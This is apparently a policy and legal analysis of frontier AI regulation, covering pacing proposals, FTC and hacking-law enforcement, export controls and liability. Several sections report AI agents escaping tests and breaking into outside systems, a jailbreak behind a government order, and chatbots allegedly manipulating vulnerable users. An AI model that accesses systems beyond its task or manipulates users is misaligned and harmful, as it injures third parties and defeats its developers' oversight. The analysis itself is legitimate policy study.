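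Anthropic is doing some of this voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to work on security and alignment. If 60 days would be safer, Sacks's question applies again: what is stopping Anthropic from waiting that long?

The developers answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by acting selfishly although both would gain from restraint. Suppose two companies have each finished a model and can either test it for three months or release it now. These invented profits, in billions of dollars, show the problem:

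| | B tests | B releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 13 |
| **A releases now** | A 13, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

Both companies earn less when both rush than when both test, because an accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits. But A earns more by releasing now whatever B does. It earns $13 billion instead of $10 billion if B tests, and $6 billion instead of $2 billion if B also rushes. B reasons the same way, so they end up with $6 billion each instead of $10 billion. With a $5 billion fine for skipping the tests, A would earn $8 billion instead of $10 billion by rushing if B tests, and $1 billion instead of $2 billion if B rushes, so both would test.

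The argument is sound if real profits follow this pattern, but outsiders cannot easily check, and the companies have an interest in claiming that they do. Some of their actions suggest that a company can afford to act alone, at least for a while. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the July break-in. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the company also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

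These steps are small next to what Amodei thinks is necessary. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If, as he optimistically supposes, six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei said could make a real difference. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

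BNN Bloomberg takes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure, which is consistent with the developers' argument. The gap is also consistent with Anthropic wanting credit for caution while giving up little. Either explanation is a reason to put the longer wait into law, where it would not depend on Anthropic's motives.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the same dilemma could arise between them and American developers. Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. This may preserve the American lead, but the case for slowing down at home then depends partly on whether these separate measures work.

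### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The two proposals share many requirements. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. It would also have Congress preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan notes that OpenAI left "severe risk" undefined and called for enforceable consequences without specifying them.

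The companies disagree about who should be able to block a model's release. Under one proposal, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

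If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff to evaluate only two, the third could release its model without a finished evaluation. Khan objects that this weakens the rule when CAISI is overloaded, and would prefer a short, fixed extension or funding that keeps pace with the number of releases.

OpenAI withholds a veto because it believes a strong system should have several sources of expertise and no single gatekeeper. Khan accepts this reason as legitimate, since it keeps a government censor from standing between a company and its users. Publicity and later liability may be enough for most risks, but they are weakest against a catastrophe because neither can undo a release that the evaluator warned about.

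Khan also questions the reliance on private auditors, which is part of Anthropic's approach too. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and with fewer conflicts of interest. Anthropic does say that ideally a government agency could do this work.

By December OpenAI seemed to be taking a firmer position. Its leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios column. That column, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

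### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of sale. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts this with Amodei's federal agency and with Altman's preference for an international forum modeled on the UN's nuclear watchdog.

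Musk, who controls xAI, has mostly endorsed other people's plans. He praised Hassabis's proposal and responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest labs all backed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Supporting a slower pace does not mean supporting any particular statute, though.

Meta's position is less clear. Axios heard that summer that Mark Zuckerberg was writing his own memo, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter on pacing.

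The developers also disagree about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Anthropic did not sign a letter in which rival labs supported them, as Willison noted, though the company said it had never advocated a ban. This matters for frontier rules because an agency can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

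### The employees' letter and the critics who want more

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Zhao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

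The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter does not demand that anyone use these tools yet. OpenAI endorsed it, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

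The signatures are useful evidence about competition, because people inside several rival companies said that no lab could risk slowing down alone. They are weaker evidence about the danger, because the signatories were self-selected and many of them work for companies that already supported some regulation.

Many safety advocates think the companies are asking for far too little. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's stand on liability but considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful work by developers can make superintelligence safe. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the research group AI Futures Project, goes further than testing each model and proposes domestic regulation to control when developers may build AI above a given capability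 level.

If Häggström is right, a good evaluation regime could even do harm by making a reckless project look responsible. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that developers can make the technology safe if they have enough time. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this.

Karpf takes the warnings as a reason to give Amodei less power. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and in September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the incentives that make frontier rules necessary are also a reason not to let the companies police themselves.

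## What fraud, consumer protection and other general laws reach

General law works well against people who use AI to cheat or attack others, and fairly well against companies that lie about their models. It is weak against a developer that did not lie or intend harm, even if its model is dangerous. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computers that nobody had told them to enter, and by mid-October prosecutors had filed no charges.

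### What the government has to prove

An offense is made up of elements, the facts that the government must prove. If any element is missing, the case fails, however bad the outcome was.

Wire fraud is a federal crime that can bring 20 years in prison. It has four elements:

- a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property
- a false statement or promise important enough to influence the victim
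- intent to defraud
- an electronic communication that crosses a state or national border

The scheme does not have to succeed.

Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC power over deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead. A practice can be unfair without a false statement. According to the law firm Reed Smith, an unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

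The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its basic offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information. Another clause covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage, meaning that they ignore a serious risk they know about, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

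Here is how these laws apply to four cases:

| Case | Wire fraud | FTC Act | CFAA | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A scammer uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice and asks for $8,000 | Yes | Yes | Only if he also breaks into a computer | Nothing |
| A developer advertises 1,000 hours of safety tests but ran ten | Yes, if it lied to get customers' money | Yes, as deception | No | Intent, if the claim was an honest mistake, but the FTC doesn't need it |
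| A developer learns that its unreleased model could help black out a city, and tells nobody | No | Probably not | No | A false statement and a completed injury |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers, though no person meant it to | No | Perhaps, as unfairness | Doubtful | Intent |

AI makes no difference to the law in the first case. The hard part is finding the scammer, who may live abroad. The company that supplied the voice model is mostly safe from liability, because the FTC now holds a supplier responsible for a customer's deception only if the supplier wrote the deceptive marketing itself, sold something inherently deceptive, or had reason to know that particular customer would use the product to break the law.

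Consumer protection law is meant for the second case, although its penalties are modest. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for customers. A developer can also avoid such penalties by publishing nothing about its safety tests, because the FTC then has no claim to check. Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks therefore make general law more useful, because they produce statements that can turn out to be false.

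A developer that stays silent about a dangerous model is the hardest of the four to reach. Silence is deceptive mainly when it makes a sales pitch misleading, and an unreleased model isn't being sold. The unfairness test covers practices that are "likely" to injure people, so in theory the FTC could act before a blackout. But it would have to show that a blackout was likely while the model was still on the company's own servers. A developer that sells shares to the public has to disclose important risks to investors, which may reveal some of the danger. But securities law protects those investors from a bad purchase and does little for people who lose power.

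AI agents have begun breaking into other companies' systems during testing. This weakens an argument that supporters of existing law can make, that an unreleased model harms nobody and so there is nothing to punish yet.

### The FTC's cases since 2024

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies that had allegedly used AI to deceive or harm consumers. These are the main outcomes from that group and from later cases:

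| Company | What the FTC objected to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | Selling a "robot lawyer" as a substitute for a human one | $193,000 for customers |
| Rytr | A writing tool that could produce fake reviews | Order in 2024, set aside in December 2025 |
| Workado | Claiming that its AI detector was 98% accurate, when the FTC found 53% | No fine; notices to customers and monitoring |
| Click Profit | Misleading promises of income from online stores | Over $20 million in judgments against the founders |
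| Air AI | Misleading claims about business growth and earnings | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Falsely claiming to offer AI-powered "active listening" for marketing | $930,000 in total |

The law firm Benesch reported the Click Profit and Workado results, and the FTC (2026) reported the Cox figure. The FTC suspended most of the Air AI judgment because the company and its operators could not pay it, according to CFO Dive. They will pay less than a third of one percent of the judgment.

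Apart from Rytr, these companies all got into trouble for what they told customers. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, counted only three cases over deceptive AI marketing filed between April 2025 and February 2026. The record shows that the FTC can deal with false claims about AI products, but none of these cases tested whether it can police the safety of a frontier model.

The Rytr case is the most informative because the FTC came to doubt its own legal theory. Rytr's tool wrote unlimited reviews from a few words of input. In 2024 the FTC said that offering the tool was unfair and gave customers the means to deceive, and Rytr accepted an order that banned it from selling such a tool. Two Republican commissioners dissented, objecting that the complaint described potential injury without alleging any actual injury and gave too little weight to benefits such as saving time.

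One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the commission voted two to none to set aside its order against the toolmaker. In the FTC's announcement, its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, said it was wrong to condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The agency was still pursuing businesses it suspected of deceiving consumers, and about half an hour later it said it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on reviews.

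Andreessen Horowitz recommends much the same approach. It is reasonable for fake reviews, since a shopper misled by one loses perhaps the price of a small purchase. But if a model can help attack a power grid and also has many legitimate uses, the FTC would have to wait for an attack before acting. How much general law covers depends partly on who runs the agency, because a later commission could read "likely to cause" more broadly and no court has ruled on the Rytr theory.

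The FTC can also extend its powers in ways that safety advocates would not like. In a proposed policy statement, it warned companies that they may deceive consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

Budget and staffing also limit enforcement. The FTC had about $426 million for fiscal 2025, and Ferguson told Congress that spring that he planned to shrink the staff to about 1,100 people. Those employees also review mergers and pursue other consumer fraud. These limits support Andreessen Horowitz's call for more enforcement money.

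### State attorneys general

Some state attorneys general have explained how their consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, pointed to an advisory in which California's attorney general said that the state's unfair business practices and civil rights laws already protect people from the misuse of AI. An advisory creates no new duty, but it makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know these laws applied.

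Settlements have been few and modest. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over the company's claims about how rarely the software made mistakes. Pieces paid no fine. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million, partly over an AI underwriting model that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

California's attorney general has since opened an inquiry into the break-ins by OpenAI's agents (Mills 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). The inquiry bears more directly on the dispute over frontier AI rules than any earlier state action under general law.

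### Mythos and the break-ins of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model whose hacking ability changed federal policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI until then. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

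Anthropic chose to test Mythos for this, disclose what it found and hold the model back. No federal law required any of this. A company that kept such findings quiet would be like the developer in the third row of the table of cases.

The break-ins belong in the fourth row. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and they carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700.

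Other companies then looked at their own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, and later found a fourth case. Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for a similar intrusion, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

For a legal system that acts after harm, it matters a great deal who finds out and how soon:

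| Break-in | When it happened | Who discovered it | When others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Outside researchers | When the researchers exposed it |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From July 11 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it on July 16; OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible |
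| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Before July 30 | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |

No regulator discovered any of these incidents. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

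The Medicare case is the best documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. An internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get nonpublic data from one government institute, then hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and nonpublic data.

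OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m., through an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. The warning came 83 days after the break-in, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

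OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent read patient records, personal information or passwords. Without such evidence, privacy law has little application. Australia's criminal law requires proof that a person intended the unauthorized access. The law firm Sparke Helmore thinks this could be difficult to prove when an AI model acts on its own.

American law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-ins either. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that state frontier AI laws require companies to report only much more serious incidents, so investigators have to rely on powers from other laws or go to court.

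### The missing intent

Prosecutors have trouble with these cases because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). OpenAI did not tell its models to attack Hugging Face. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say any of these companies intended the hacks. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current CFAA.

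The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. If you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, he said, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. A company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits on the job for its benefit, because courts attribute the employee's intent to the company. But that rule depends on the employee being a person who can form an intent. In August, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarized an appeals court ruling in its headline as meaning that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but its user might.

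The user's intent is easier to prove when a company sends an agent somewhere on purpose than when its models enter a system against its wishes, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Perplexity, an AI company, deliberately sent its shopping agent into Amazon's systems and continued after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon sued, and a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA, though ICLE notes that an appeals court put the resulting injunction on hold.

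Cohen and colleagues think recklessness could fill the gap. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, given them a hacking task and left one indirect link to the outside world, so a prosecutor could argue that the company ignored an obvious risk. They compare this to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did more damage than he had planned.

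The comparison with Morris helps less than they suggest, because he wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the damage. The recklessness clause also applies only to defendants who accessed a computer intentionally, though they need only have been reckless about the damage. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI was reckless could therefore still lose the case by failing to prove intentional access.

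Whether the test was reckless is also debatable. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares it to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. Companies routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to contain this one. That excuse is weaker for the Medicare agent, which was supposed to be doing ordinary research.

The attorney Elimu Kajunju made a more promising argument to Johnson about future break-ins. He said only the first company could honestly claim it didn't know its models could do this, and he thinks a company that lets it happen again after several incidents acts at least knowingly. A court might agree, although a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent is about to enter a particular computer.

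The government has shown little interest in testing how far these laws reach. FBI director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau needed to go after people who build models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the department would investigate if anyone associated with AI violated criminal law.

California law is slightly more favorable to victims. Since January 2026, defendants there cannot argue in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, and a nonprofit is relying on this rule in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The state's computer crime law still requires the nonprofit to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

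Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the CFAA to the operators of AI agents. This is the kind of narrow fix that the existing-law camp says it supports. Congress could close the gap shown by the break-ins without regulating how anyone trains a model. Bailey doubts the change would help much, partly because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The change also wouldn't solve the problem of the 83 days, because prosecutors can't act on a break-in they don't know about.

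### Whether the FTC can fill the gap

The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, so its investigation may be the best test of the existing-law position. *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026) reported the inquiry on September 30, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency has demanded information from both companies. A subpoena can uncover much of what a developer would otherwise not disclose, but the agency first has to know there is something to ask about.

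Data security offers a precedent. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times and stole customers' payment card details. No federal statute set security standards for hotels, but in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) an appeals court let the FTC sue over careless security as an unfair practice. The FTC could similarly argue that running powerful agents without proper containment is unfair to anyone the agents hack.

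However, it would need an injury to consumers, and the known victims are mostly companies and governments. The leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images, which LawAI lists among the incidents, is one of the few clear examples of injured consumers.

The FTC would also have to define proper containment. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security program, because the order did not explain what the company had to do. Security engineers had decades of practice to draw on, more than exists for containing AI agents. Specific containment requirements for AI agents would be close to a frontier rule, and the FTC would probably be writing them with fewer AI specialists than CAISI has.

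### The Fable 5 order

The government found one existing power that could stop a model, export controls, which led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter imposing the controls arrived on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch. The controls covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

The order applied to people inside the country because American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens in San Francisco. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

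The government seems to have been concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws.

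Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable blocked without explaining why, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). It also pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 approved partners. Fable was available to the public again by mid-July, with new guardrails that Londoño says sent users to weaker models more often. Nobody published the conditions for approval during this unofficial licensing.

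This gives some support to the case for relying on existing law. When officials thought a model was dangerous, they stopped it within days, without waiting for Congress, and loosened the restrictions as their worries eased. Dean Ball, who wrote the White House AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the administration was probably overreacting but called its concerns "100 percent legitimate".

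But hardly anyone defended the process. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI. In Bullock's view, this may have been legally questionable, and it gave Anthropic no due process. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the Commerce Department's export powers, exempts the department's decisions under it from the usual public notice requirements and from most ordinary court review. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based". Industry representatives told Politico they were afraid to ask for clearer rules in case the government retaliated.

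Anthropic, which supports a statutory power to block models, said the order fell short of a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sacks opposed the restrictions for a different reason, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that limiting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

The order's narrow reach is an even bigger problem for the existing-law position. Export controls stopped Fable only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough. A company that verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power company. The order also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from running the models internally. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal during that kind of internal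 use, a week after the government sent its letter about Fable.

### Applying the marginal-risk test

Anthropic defended Fable by saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, blocking Fable removed almost no danger. Axios reports that two security evaluations found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. By Andreessen Horowitz's standard, the order was hard to justify on the evidence that Anthropic saw.

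Mythos Preview does better on the test, because a seven-month jump in the ability to exploit flaws is a real marginal risk, at least until competitors catch up. The choice of baseline is therefore important. In April an attacker with Mythos would have had abilities that no public model offered, but by the following winter an ordinary subscription might provide much the same abilities.

If regulators compare every model only with the one before it, they may never find a reason to act. Suppose each new model makes a break-in 10 percent cheaper than its predecessor did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the cost has fallen to

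0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

of where it started, a drop of about 65 percent. Comparing each model with a world without AI avoids this problem, and it is closer to what Andreessen Horowitz's definition says.

The test fits the agents' break-ins poorly because human hackers could have entered the same systems. The difference with AI was that nobody had ordered the break-ins. The threat of prison can deter a human hacker but not a model, so any deterrent has to work on the developer, against whom the law on intent is weakest.

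### Evidence that would settle the point

A court could settle the criminal question by deciding whether a company that knew its agents had escaped before is "intentionally" accessing a computer when they hack the next one. A conviction would show that the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is adequate, while a dismissal for lack of intent would show the existing-law camp the kind of gap it wants demonstrated before it supports a new law.

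The FTC's investigation could show whether consumer protection law can require precautions. If the FTC ordered developers to contain their test agents, and the order didn't rely on any false advertisement, that would be strong evidence for the existing-law position. A settlement over exaggerated safety claims would be much weaker evidence, because everyone already agrees that the FTC can punish those.

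Better records would show how soon victims are usually told. According to an Axios report that LawAI cites, investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic and outside groups are looking into tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. For any case that affected outsiders, the companies could publish when it happened, when they noticed it and when they told the victim. If most victims heard within a few days, Medicare was an unlucky exception, but if delays of two or three months are common, general law is starting far too late.

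The dispute over Fable needs a fairly simple experiment. CAISI could give Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and a leading Chinese model the same hacking tasks, with and without the jailbreak, and publish the scores. Similar scores would mean that the government had little justification for shutting down a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If Fable scored far higher, the officials were right to worry, but they should have shared their evidence.

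## Whether liability can prevent a catastrophe

The threat of a lawsuit makes a developer more careful only if the developer expects that victims would win and that it would have to pay them. David Sacks counts on product liability to create that expectation. American courts have so far given frontier developers very little guidance on what to expect.

### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a patient dies at the clinic during the four-day blackout, after a hacker used a model to break into the power company's control systems. If the patient's family sues the model's developer for negligence, it has to prove four things:

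- duty: the developer owed care to people like the patient
- breach: it failed to take reasonable care
- causation: that failure led to the death, and closely enough for a court to hold the developer responsible
- damage: the patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates

A death easily meets the last requirement. A shop that lost only four days of sales would probably get nothing, because courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

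The family could lose if the court found that the defendant owed them no duty of care. A tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 New York blackout sued the power company, Con Edison. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected the claim, although Con Edison had been grossly negligent. The landlord, not the tenant, was the company's customer for that part of the building, and the judges did not want to expose the company to suits from an enormous number of people, a reason that applies more strongly to larger disasters.

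The hacker's crime may also break the chain of causation. Courts often refuse to hold a careless company responsible for what a criminal did later, unless the crime was foreseeable. The family would argue that it was, especially if the developer had measured the model's hacking ability before release. The developer would answer that people hacked power companies before AI, and that this hacker could have used another model.

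Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees a deeper problem with breach. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask how carefully the driver drove, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a small car would have been safer than an SUV. Weil expects judges to treat AI the same way and ask whether the developer skipped an available technique that would have prevented the injury. If nobody yet knows how to prevent that kind of injury, the developer may not be negligent, however risky it was to train the model.

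Judges often decide what is reasonable by looking at what an industry normally does, and frontier developers have few settled customs. But a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. A judge in an AI case would still need to identify a known precaution, like the radio, that the developer could have taken.

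Under product liability, a plaintiff must prove a defect in the product instead of a breach of duty. Tech Policy Press describes three kinds of defect. The first is a manufacturing defect, such as shipping a model with the wrong weights, which is not the concern here. The second is a missing warning, which matters more to users than to the patient, who never used the model. The third is a design defect, for which courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury without raising the price or reducing performance too much. Weil thinks this test is so close to negligence in practice that product liability would not help victims much.

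The family reaches that question only if the model counts as a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article. Weil adds that even if courts do, product liability would probably not cover free models or models tuned for a single customer.

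Strict liability, an older doctrine, would avoid much of this. It makes people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, because these activities are uncommon and stay dangerous even with reasonable care. Weil believes courts could put frontier AI in the same category if they understood the risks as he does. He doesn't expect them to, because judges would find it strange to treat a kind of software development like blasting.

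### What the courts have decided

The leading cases concern chatbots, and mostly suicides. None of these rulings settles whether a developer is liable:

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What has happened | What remains undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot app manipulated a 14-year-old, who killed himself | A judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025; the parties settled in January 2026 | Whether the app was defective and caused the death |
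| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old to kill himself | A judge grouped it with similar cases in February 2026 | Product status, defect and causation |
| Suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he killed | Pending in California state court | Whether OpenAI is liable for a user's violence |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to the same man's suicide | A federal judge refused to pause or dismiss the case in April 2026 | All the questions about liability |
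| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan his attack | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case | Foreseeability, duty to warn and free speech |

*Garcia* went furthest. Judge Anne Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also let the plaintiff argue that Google was liable as a component maker, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains.

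At that point in a case, a judge assumes the complaint is accurate and asks whether those facts would support a claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, overstates the ruling by writing that the court cleanly resolved the matter as a design defect.

An appeals court never reviewed the ruling. ABC 17 News reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with the boy's mother, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the judge then dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause. A settlement can compensate a family, but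 it sets no precedent on defect or causation.

In *Raine*, OpenAI disputes causation. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) then brought *Raine* together with other suits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve in all. The order covers case management and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

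California's judges may not follow Conway. In earlier litigation there over teenagers' mental health, a judge ruled that social media platforms were not products for liability purposes but let the negligence claims go ahead. In Europe, the strict liability rules that Constantin describes settle the question by statute from December 9, 2026, though victims must still prove a defect.

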